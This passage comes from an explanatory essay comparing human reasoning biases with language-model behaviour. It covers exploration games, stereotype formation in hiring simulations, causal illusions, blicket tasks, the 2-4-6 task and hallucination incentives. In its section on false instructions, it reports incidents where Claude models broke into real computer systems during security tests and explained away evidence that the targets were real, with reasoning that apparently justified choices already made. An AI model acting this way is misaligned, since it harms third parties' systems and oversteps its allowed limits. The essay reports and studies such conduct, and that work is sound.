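where T is the number of rounds and t is the number of times the player has used the element. After 100 rounds, an element the player has never used scores 2.1, and one used nine times scores 0.7. The other reason is what the element could lead to, which they call empowerment. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People took both into account. The models without reasoning training mostly went by uncertainty and gave almost no weight to empowerment. Raising the temperature made them try more new pairs, but most of those pairs failed.

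To find out why, the researchers looked inside the larger Llama, which processes its input through 80 layers in turn. The signals for uncertainty and for the model's eventual choice were strongest in the first two layers, while the signal for empowerment peaked at layer 72. The researchers conclude that the model makes its choice before it has computed where an element might lead.

The positions of the signals are weak evidence for this. The model gives no answer until all 80 layers have run, and an early signal may predict the choice just because the choice partly depends on it. Switching off the empowerment signal made the model's choices reflect empowerment even less, so the late layers still influenced the choice. The problem also differs from stopping after two beads. The model had the results of all its earlier attempts in the prompt but seems to have used only part of that information.

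Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, check its past attempts and look for useful elements didn't help significantly (43 elements, p = 0.30). But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human average, so training a model to reason seems to matter more here than prompting it to reason. As in Liu's grammar task, other differences between o1 and GPT-4o may explain part of the gap. Lists of the game's combinations are also easy to find online, so o1 may have memorized some.

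Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately and found that reasoning models showed the most promise at exploitation. This fits Guiomar's finding that longer reasoning mainly improved the use of evidence. The large gain in Little Alchemy may be specific to that game, where general knowledge about humans and aliens helps the player decide what to try.

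### How equal groups come to look different

Exploring too little can also produce stereotypes. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022), people played a game set in a fictional city with four groups of residents. In each of 40 rounds, the player asked a member of one group to help with a small business and earned a cent if that person helped. In the main version, members of every group helped 90% of the time, but the players didn't know this.

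The researchers first simulated players that had no loyalty to any group and no limits on memory. These programs used Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance exploring and exploiting. The program keeps a range of plausible values for how often each group helps. In every round, it draws one value at random from each range, asks the group with the highest draw, and updates that group's range with the result. Its average estimate for a group is

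(1 + times the group helped) / (2 + times the program asked)

The estimate for each group starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. If a group has helped 18 times out of 20, its estimate is 19/22, or 86%, while the estimate for a group the program has never asked is still 50%. The program's estimate for the favoured group is now fairly accurate, but its estimates for the others are much too low, which gives it little reason to ask them.

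People did much the same. In an experiment with 2,005 participants, those who chose for themselves met their favourite group about 20 times and their least favourite about six. The table shows how many times out of 100 requests they thought each group would help, and the right answer in every cell is 90.

| Participants | Perceived best group | Second | Third | Perceived worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
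| Chose for themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Watched another player's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Watched the choices, with the results in a different order | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| Met every group ten times | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

People who only watched were at least as biased as those who chose, so the lopsided sample is enough to create the bias, even without a sense of control. Part of the spread is due to chance, because equally helpful groups rarely help equally often in ten meetings, and even the people in the last row saw differences. The effect was also smaller than in an earlier experiment with 399 people. People who chose rated the groups further apart than people who met every group equally, by a standardised difference of 1.14 in the earlier experiment and 0.43 in this one.

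Whether the players made an error depends on whether we judge their earnings or their beliefs. They lost no money by staying with one group, because the others were no better. But their beliefs about the other groups were wrong, and at the end of the game they used those beliefs to advise friends who were about to visit the city. When the groups' rates did differ, from 10% to 90%, players mostly chose the best group and judged the groups more accurately.

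*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) turned the game into one about hiring. It has 20 jobs of four types, which differ in how much competence and warmth people expect from the worker. Doctors are high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. In each round, the player fills one job by choosing among applicants, one from each group, and sees only whether the person they hired succeeded. Every applicant again has a 90% chance of success.

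Once a Reku had done well as a custodian, players tended to hire Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers too. Generalising between similar jobs is a sensible inductive bias for a manager, but here it led players to apply a lucky result to a whole class of jobs. They ended up hiring different groups for different kinds of work, and then rated the groups as differing in competence and trustworthiness.

### Language models play the hiring game

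Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the hiring game to language models, with 30 runs for each model and type of prompt. They measured segregation with a stratification index. If p is the share of a group's hires that fall in each of the four job types, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

index = 2 − (average H over the groups)

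H is 0 for a group that does only one type of job and 2 for a group spread evenly over all four. The index is therefore 2 under complete segregation, 1 if each group divides its hires equally between two types of job, and 0 if every group is spread evenly over all four.

| Who does the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, with chain of thought | 0.89 |
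| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The most advanced models from each family averaged 1.39. The trade publication Tech Brew describes how this happens. When someone a model had hired turned out, purely by chance, to be a poor doctor, the model avoided hiring that person's group as doctors and hired its members as janitors instead.

Newer and larger models segregated more in every family that Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's segregation index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. However, newer models do better on a standard test of prejudice in single answers. The researchers suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, which gives them more to act on. That is plausible, but a weak model can look unbiased without being fair, as in Malberg's tests. For example, a model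 that gave every job to the Tufa, the group named first in the prompt, would score about 0. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

### Paying players to explore

If people segregate because they lose something by exploring, reducing that loss should make them segregate less. Bai and colleagues tested three ways to do this with 807 people. They paid some players a bonus for variety, lowered the success rate for others, and gave a third set random travel restrictions that usually made two of the groups unavailable. All three changes made hiring more varied and, to a lesser extent, narrowed the differences people saw between the groups.

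Lowering the success rate to 10% reduced segregation in the models too, since there is little reason to repeat a first choice that usually fails. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 with chain of thought, but still 1.23 without it. GPT-4o's assignments were close to random when it answered directly. But when Wu and colleagues set the jobs' success rates to GPT-4o's estimates of realistic rates, which ranged from 6% to 87%, the model's index rose to 0.82.

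Chain of thought and higher temperatures made little difference at the original success rate, and asking the models to be fair worked only some of the time. In a version about resettling refugees, more information about the applicants helped. Adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. Models may rely on group membership partly because they have no better way to explain the results.

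The bonus worked best. It was worth

1 / (1 + n)

points, where n is the number of people from the same group that the model had already hired for that type of job. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would.

This is better evidence of how well models follow incentives than of whether they learn to explore. The model earns a bonus of 1 point for hiring from a group it has never hired for that type of job, and 0.2 for a group it has hired four times. If all groups have the same success rate, rotating among them earns the most points, whatever the model believes about them. The bonus rewards variety even when there is nothing left to learn, and Wu and colleagues found that it can lower the success rate when groups really do suit different jobs. A real employer has to judge how much the information gained from a hire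 is worth. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes the choice as one between hiring from groups with a proven record and hiring from under-represented groups to learn more about them.

### Could the models have copied this?

Tufa lawyers and Weki janitors don't appear in human writing outside the psychology papers themselves. The models can't have learned these stereotypes from text the way they might learn one about lazy Italians, so this is the best evidence so far against simple copying.

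Wu and colleagues also checked whether the same groups got the same jobs in every run, using a score that is low when the pattern repeats. It averaged 0.52 for the models, which usually arrived at a new pattern each time, and was 0.47 for people. They then replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the invented groups' jobs with jobs that people associate with these applicants. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash segregated about as strongly as before, but their scores were only 0.14 to 0.30 because they mostly reproduced a familiar pattern.

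Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception. When it answered directly, its score for variation between runs was only 0.30 with the invented groups, so it tended to give the same groups the same jobs. To test for such leanings, Wu and colleagues had each model fill 400 single vacancies with no history to learn from. Every index was below the 0.25 they expected from random assignment, but that figure applies to 40 hires, when each group has only about ten and chance makes the spread uneven. For 400 random hires, the index should be about 0.02. Claude's was 0.23 and Qwen's 0.19 when they answered directly, so both probably had some leaning from the start, which early successes could have strengthened. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an index of 0.04 with no history and a score of 0.60 for variation between runs.

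Some evidence also supports a shared cause. The bonus and the lower success rate reduced segregation in both people and models, and the simulated players segregated without having seen human text. The simulations show that learning only from one's own choices is enough to produce the error, but not that language models choose the same way.

The models may still have copied something more general from human writing, the expectation that groups specialise. Staying with whatever worked first could just as well lead a player to hire one group for everything, so giving each group its own kind of work suggests this expectation. The line "jobs may require different kinds of skills" in the prompt may have encouraged it too. Later models may also have been trained on text about the Toma City experiments, and Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers on human biases can become self-fulfilling when models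 imitate the behaviour described in them. Such imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models also segregated strongly (1.13 on average) in the refugee version, which used the names of four very small peoples from Russia.

It is less clear that the models formed beliefs about the groups, because Wu and colleagues mainly measured hiring. In a version where the groups' success rates did differ, from 75% to 90%, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. But 40 rounds allow only two or three hires per group for each type of job, too few for anyone to tell 90% from 85%. A better test would have the models rate the groups' competence and trustworthiness after the original game, as the human players did.

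## Seeing false causes and testing only the favoured idea

More evidence won't help a learner that makes the wrong comparison or only runs tests that its guess is bound to pass. Psychologists study both problems with simple experiments, which researchers have repeated with language models.

### Medicines that do nothing

Suppose 20 patients take a pill and 16 of them recover. The pill seems to work, until we hear that 16 out of 20 patients who didn't take it recovered too. *Contingency* is the chance of the effect with the cause minus the chance without it:

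16/20 − 16/20 = 0

If only 8 of the untreated patients had recovered, the contingency would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

In the usual experiment, people see between 20 and 100 patient records and then rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). When the contingency is zero, psychologists take any rating above 0 as a sign of an *illusion of causality*, a belief in a causal link that the evidence doesn't support. The intuition is "I took the pill and felt better, so it works", which ignores everyone who felt better without it.

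In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) had three models rate treatments from 1,000 lists of records, all with zero contingency. The treatments ranged from invented drugs to paracetamol. They also had the models write headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations, and counted the headlines worded as causal claims, such as one in which clean air in Hilo drives a craving for avocado toast. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, repeated the ratings with the same models, ten times per list.

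| Model | Mean rating, 2024 | Mean rating, 2025 | Ratings of 0, 2024 | Headlines claiming a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.2 | 75.7 | 0% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 40.5 | 12.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 33.1 | 28.5% | 28.9% |

A small sample can hide a real effect, so zero isn't quite the right answer. If 16 out of 20 patients recovered in each group, a doctor who assumed that the pill couldn't do harm, and knew nothing else about it, should expect it to raise the recovery rate by roughly 10 percentage points. In the one list printed in the 2025 paper, 26 patients took the medicine and only six didn't, and half of each group recovered. (The paper's summary of this list gives 13 recoveries out of 16 in both groups, but the contingency is zero either way.) With so few untreated patients, the same reasoning gives about 18 points. Uncertainty from small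 samples could therefore explain a rating of 10 or 20, but not 75. Medical knowledge doesn't explain the ratings either, since the models rated invented and unnamed treatments at least as highly as real ones.

It is less clear that the models were making the human mistake. The prompt asked for a number with no explanation and described 50 as "quite effective", and Claude's median rating was 50. A model that avoids the ends of a scale would give ratings that look like a causal illusion, however it interpreted the records. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had no human group to compare with. They didn't include treatments that helped or harmed patients, so we can't tell whether the ratings depended at all on how treatment and outcome were related in the records.

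Carro and colleagues expected models to pick up biases that show in human language, but not biases that people learn only from experience, which is how people usually acquire this illusion. The models' headlines fit the first expectation. In an earlier study, people writing press releases presented correlations as causes 22% of the time, which is within the range of the three models. The models may well have copied that habit from journalism, but copying is a weaker explanation for their ratings.

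The obvious remedy is to count the patients in each group and compare the two recovery rates before answering. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which lessons in scientific method gave people some protection against this error. For the models, they suggest chain of thought, but they didn't test it in either paper. All three models date from 2024, so these ratings are poor evidence about what current models do when they can reason before answering.

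### One cause or two together

Some causes work alone, as when either an intruder or the wind sets off a burglar alarm. Others work only in combination, as when a heart attack requires both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility. Logicians call the first pattern a *disjunctive* ("or") rule and the second a *conjunctive* ("and") rule.

To study how people tell "or" rules from "and" rules, developmental psychologists use a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under the "or" rule, any one blicket turns on the light, while the "and" rule requires all the blickets. Suppose a new object does nothing by itself, but the machine lights up when a second object is added. Under the "or" rule, only the second object is a blicket, but under the "and" rule, both are. In earlier experiments, four-year-olds who had already seen evidence for an "and" rule used it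 to judge the new objects, while adults tended to stick with "or".

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the same evidence to eight language models, and most answered like the adults. In a longer game, the models had up to 32 steps to move objects on or off the machine, one per step, before saying which objects were blickets. They did worse under the "and" rule, especially with eight objects instead of four.

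Part of the problem was how the models explored. When they received the records of a program that always made the most informative move, their answers under the "and" rule improved. But GPT-4o still did worse with "and" than with "or", so it also drew worse conclusions under the "and" rule even when it had good evidence. DeepSeek's reasoning model was nearly perfect with the same records.

Whether the "and" rule is harder to identify than the "or" rule depends on how the player tests the objects. Take four objects, A to D, of which A and B are blickets. There are 15 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 30 explanations. Suppose the player tests each object alone. If the rule is "or", these four tests identify the rule and the blickets, because A and B light the machine and C and D don't. If the rule is "and", no object lights the machine alone, and 11 explanations are left.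 Now suppose the player starts with all four objects on the machine and leaves out one at a time. If the rule is "and", four tests are enough, because the light goes off only without A or without B. If the rule is "or", the light stays on each time, and 11 explanations are left.

So the "and" rule is harder mainly for players who begin with single objects. GX-Chen's program needed about the same number of moves under either rule. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults choose their own tests on four objects and found that people do tend to begin with single objects. The adults averaged 9.6 tests under the "and" rule and 6.4 under the "or" rule. The table shows how often people and newer models got both the rule and the blickets right.

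| Player | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 46% | 4% |

Under the "and" rule, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the outcomes of their own choices. The third group may also have been misled, if they thought the results came from the tests they had proposed.

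For the models, GX-Chen and colleagues tried a remedy based on eliminating hypotheses:

1. Ask the model for possible rules, written as short programs, and reject duplicates until there are enough different ones.
2. Treat all of them as equally likely.
3. Ask the model for the move that would eliminate as many as possible.
4. Make the move, run every program on the result, and delete the ones that got it wrong. Then go back to step 3.

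They started with 16 to 96 different rules. With enough rules, the model explored more efficiently and did as well under "and" as under "or".

This replaces a prior that favours one rule with one that weights all rules equally. As with the apples and pears, the change hurts performance wherever the old prior was right. The short programs also take over checking each rule against the evidence, so some of the gain may come from more reliable checking rather than from the new prior.

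GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models inherited their preference for "or" from text, most of which adults wrote. They call this speculation, and the models' resemblance to adults is weak evidence for it. Adults have had many more years than four-year-olds to learn that one cause is usually enough. If that is generally true, a model could learn it from accurate descriptions of alarms, switches and illnesses, without reading an adult's mistake about a machine like this one. Adults and models would then share a prior that works well in ordinary life but badly on the machine. The habit of testing single objects first could produce much the same gap. Separating these explanations would require training models on texts that differ in how often causes work together, which nobody has done.

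### The 2-4-6 task

Testing single objects first is one way to look for evidence in the wrong place. A more general one is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already think. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, hear whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they felt sure.

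Many people guess that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. They are told that both sets fit the rule. But the rule is "any rising numbers", so every set that fits their guess also fits the rule, and tests like these can never show that the guess is too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown this at once.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try, though 21 eventually found it. Those six had proposed 1.79 sets that did not fit their current guess for every set that did, compared with 0.24 for the others.

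Whether proposing sets that fit the guess is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the rule, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. All the guesses and rules below fit 2, 4, 6.

| Guess | True rule | Try a set that fits the guess | Try a set that breaks the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | Rising numbers | Always yes, so it can't expose the error | 1, 2, 3: yes, so the guess is wrong |
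| Rising numbers | Even numbers rising by two | 1, 2, 3: no, so the guess is wrong | Always no, so it can't expose the error |
| Even numbers | Rising numbers | 6, 4, 2: no, so the guess is wrong | 1, 2, 3: yes, so the guess is wrong |

Testing examples that fit a guess is a good strategy for people whose guesses are usually too broad. It misleads people in Wason's task because the first three numbers lead them to guess a rule that is too narrow.

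Jhaveri and colleagues built a larger version for language models, with new number rules and up to 45 rounds per game. They tested eleven combinations of model and setting, six with reasoning and five without, on 80 games each. With the plain instructions, the success rate ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven proposed more sets that fitted their guess than sets that didn't.

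The researchers then tried two pieces of advice that had helped people. One was to propose a set that reverses some property of the last one, such as a falling set after a rising one. The other was to look for two rules at once, DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX doesn't. This gives the player a reason to collect examples of both. The table averages the success rates.

| Setting | Plain instructions | Think in opposites | Look for two rules |
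|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning (six) | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Without reasoning (five) | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42% to 56%, applies only to the settings with reasoning. Without reasoning, three of the five models did worse with the two-rule version, perhaps because there was more to keep track of.

The same advice helps both people and models, but that doesn't show that they share a flaw. The first piece of advice nearly states the right strategy, so it could help any player that wasn't using it, whatever the reason. Confirmation bias is also only part of what limits the models' success. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though it proposed only 0.14 sets that broke its guess for every set that fitted, down from 0.50.

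The researchers then finetuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed while following the advice about opposites. Without the advice, the finetuned model won 64% of the number games, up from 41%. Its score on the blicket task also rose, from 57% to 77%, although none of the finetuning involved objects or machines. This is the best evidence here that this model, at least, has a habit of testing that affects both tasks. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained little on blickets from the same kind of training.

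Models have very likely read about the original 2-4-6 task, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers. In one game, the player sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier (a small primate), and must work out that the rule is "animals" and not the narrower "vertebrates". Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. In the models without reasoning training, 66% to 82% of tests fitted the current guess, and the best of these models won 41% of its games.

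Across the twelve models, those that ran more tests that fitted their guess tended to win fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). This is partly a result of the game's design. The three opening words always come from a category narrower than the rule, so first guesses are usually too narrow, and only a test that doesn't fit the guess can reveal this. If first guesses were too broad instead, GPT-5.2-Chat might well win fewer games by choosing tests that don't fit its guess.

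In the lost games, models also made an error that has no obvious counterpart in Wason's task. They sometimes stopped looking for a link in meaning and guessed that the words had the same first letter or the same number of vowels. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues had no human players, so we don't know whether people would do this too.

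### When the instructions were false

A wrong answer in these games has no real consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional target. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

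In July, Anthropic had taken the models' reasoning largely at face value and concluded that they attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. The September assessment accepts part of this conclusion but finds that two of the models had discounted good evidence that the systems were real. The clearest case is Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of this model each result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly described only 1.1% as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. For instance, after finding a series of real web domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

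An unreleased research model ran tests to find out whether the internet it had reached was real. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, but the model judged only 31% that way. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

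This looks like confirmation bias, but the false instruction makes the parallel imperfect. Wason didn't tell anyone that the rule was "even numbers". The models had been told something false by the people running the test, and had good reason to trust it. Suppose the instruction made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign of reality was three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After four independent signs, the simulation would still be slightly more likely:

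99/1 × (1/3)⁴ ≈ 1.2

After a fifth sign, the real internet would be more likely than a test. But such tests commonly include realistic details, according to Anthropic's July report. If that made each sign only 1.2 times as likely on the real internet as in a test, it would take 26 signs. A careful reasoner could therefore hold the wrong belief for quite a while.

The comparison with separate copies doesn't remove this problem. The copies saw each result without the earlier context, so presumably without the instruction. Some of the gap between 79% and 1.1% is the effect the instruction should have had, but we can't tell how much from the figures. Copies that had the instruction but not the model's earlier reasoning would make a fairer comparison.

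Other findings are harder to explain by the instruction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Fewer than 200 steps later, the figure was about 15%, although the instruction was the same and the evidence for a real internet had grown. It rose to about 40% right after the system condensed the model's long history for the second time. This fits the idea that the model's own earlier reasoning was sustaining the belief.

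The model's stated belief may not fully explain its behaviour either. When Anthropic inserted stronger signs that the situation was real just before a key decision, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its next action hardly changed. Some of its reasoning may have been meant to justify a course it had already chosen. In the 2-4-6 task, by contrast, people seem to be trying to find the rule but choose unhelpful tests.

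Anthropic didn't find a single cause. One suggestion is that models do much of their training in simulated environments, where "this is a simulation" is usually correct, and so lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. If so, Mythos 5, like the apple learner in the colour world, was applying a prior that had worked well in a different setting. It could then have made this error even if no human text contained it.

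Anthropic also measured biased reasoning more generally in twelve simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. A version of Mythos 5 with more training on appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure, averaged about 2.8. That training gives a model less reason to explain away evidence that it should stop, which may matter more here than advice about how to test a guess.

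## Inventing facts instead of admitting ignorance

A learner that lacks evidence can say that it doesn't know. Some people with brain damage often fail to do this. A patient with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually in heavy drinkers, may describe going to a meeting at the office yesterday when they were actually in hospital. Neurologists call this *confabulation*, which means giving a false account of facts, or of one's own reasons, without intending to deceive. The patient believes the story, and parts of it are often real memories from another time.

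Confabulation usually comes with damage to the lower front of the brain. Many neuropsychologists think this damage weakens a check that normally rejects wrong memories. Memory loss alone doesn't cause confabulation. Patients with damage only to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, may forget just as much as patients who confabulate, but they seldom invent anything.

Healthy people make milder errors of the same kind. In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words that each left out an obvious one. For example, one list included "bed, rest, awake, tired" but not "sleep". People falsely recalled the missing word 40% to 55% of the time. A list like this would normally include "sleep", so the error comes from a useful expectation about which words go together.

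AI researchers usually call a model's plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". *Just noise in the neurons* objects that a hallucination is a false perception, and language models don't perceive anything. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, prefers "confabulation", meaning that the model reconstructs an answer from patterns without recognising that it is wrong. The word doesn't fit a student who bluffs on an exam, because the student knows the answer is made up. To decide whether a model is confabulating or bluffing, we would need to know whether anything inside it registers that the answer is missing.

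### Why predicting text produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a pretrained model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. If so, copying errors from the training text can't explain all of a model's falsehoods.

Their argument begins with a sorting task. Someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible false ones, and the model has to tell them apart. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can sort them by calling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

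rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually small compared with E, since every birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the line and how often they occur in the training text.

A sorting mistake can lead to false statements in two ways. If the model puts a false statement above the line, it will produce that statement with a probability of more than 1/E, which is over twice the statement's share of the sorting task. If a calibrated model puts true statements below the line, it still gives the statements there about the right total probability, but most of that probability goes to false statements because nearly all the statements there are false.

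Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If the training text never gives the birthday, all 365 dates look equally likely, and any date the model gives will almost certainly be wrong. Answering "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but a model that did so would be very bad at predicting text. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict better just by scaling its probabilities up or down.

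To estimate how many facts the text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of a sample that consists of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

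where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers per question. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million.

The model may correctly recall facts that appeared only once in its training data. These facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts never appeared there.

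This doesn't explain every invented fact. Texts cite well-known books and papers repeatedly, yet models have often made up references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The bound also applies only to calibrated models, such as those that have just finished pretraining. It doesn't cover a database that gives its stored answers and says "I don't know" to everything else, which would never invent a fact.

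### Why grading rewards guessing

Finetuning teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave a little.

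The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the instructions stated that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and scored slightly higher than o4-mini (21.8% to 20.2%).

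Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p, the confidence, is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). Someone who is 80% sure therefore gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while someone who is 70% sure loses 0.2. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which corresponds to t = 0.2, the chance of a blind guess being right.

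They also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per mistake, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. It helped to have the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check lowers accuracy (from 49% to 36% for Grok 4), which gives developers a reason not to use it.

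This evidence shows that common tests reward guessing, but not that they cause models to guess. Experiments that change the rewards come closer to testing the cause.

### What a reward for "I don't know" achieves

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one scored −1, and "I don't know" received r, a value the researchers varied. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p), which is higher than r when p is above (1 + r)/2.

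| r | Answering pays above | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Granite: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61% / 39% / 0% | 49% / 51% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60% / 33% / 7% | 46% / 46% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 56% / 27% / 16% | 15% / 6% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48% / 10% / 41% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Before training, and with no option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Compared with that baseline, training with the highest reward reduced wrong answers by 22 percentage points and right answers by about 20. Of the answers Qwen still gave, 82% were right. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by several points.

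Granite had answered 47% of the questions correctly. If a model with that accuracy can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, it should abstain on every question once the threshold passes 47%, and Granite nearly did. The reward changes how often a model abstains, but abstaining on the questions it would get wrong requires some ability to distinguish them from those it would get right.

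Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found no consistent gain from this kind of training in a larger Qwen model. A separately trained component that judged each answer worked better on trivia questions. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the component scored worse than never answering would have.

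Stating the rewards in the prompt also helps somewhat, without any training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. They also asked for its confidence and gave it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The model answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. With these rewards, answering earns more than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 70%, so a model that judged its chances accurately would have got at most 30% of its answers wrong.

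So incentives affect how much models guess, as Kalai and colleagues' account requires. The remaining errors depend on how a model determines whether it has an answer.

### When a familiar name stands in for knowledge

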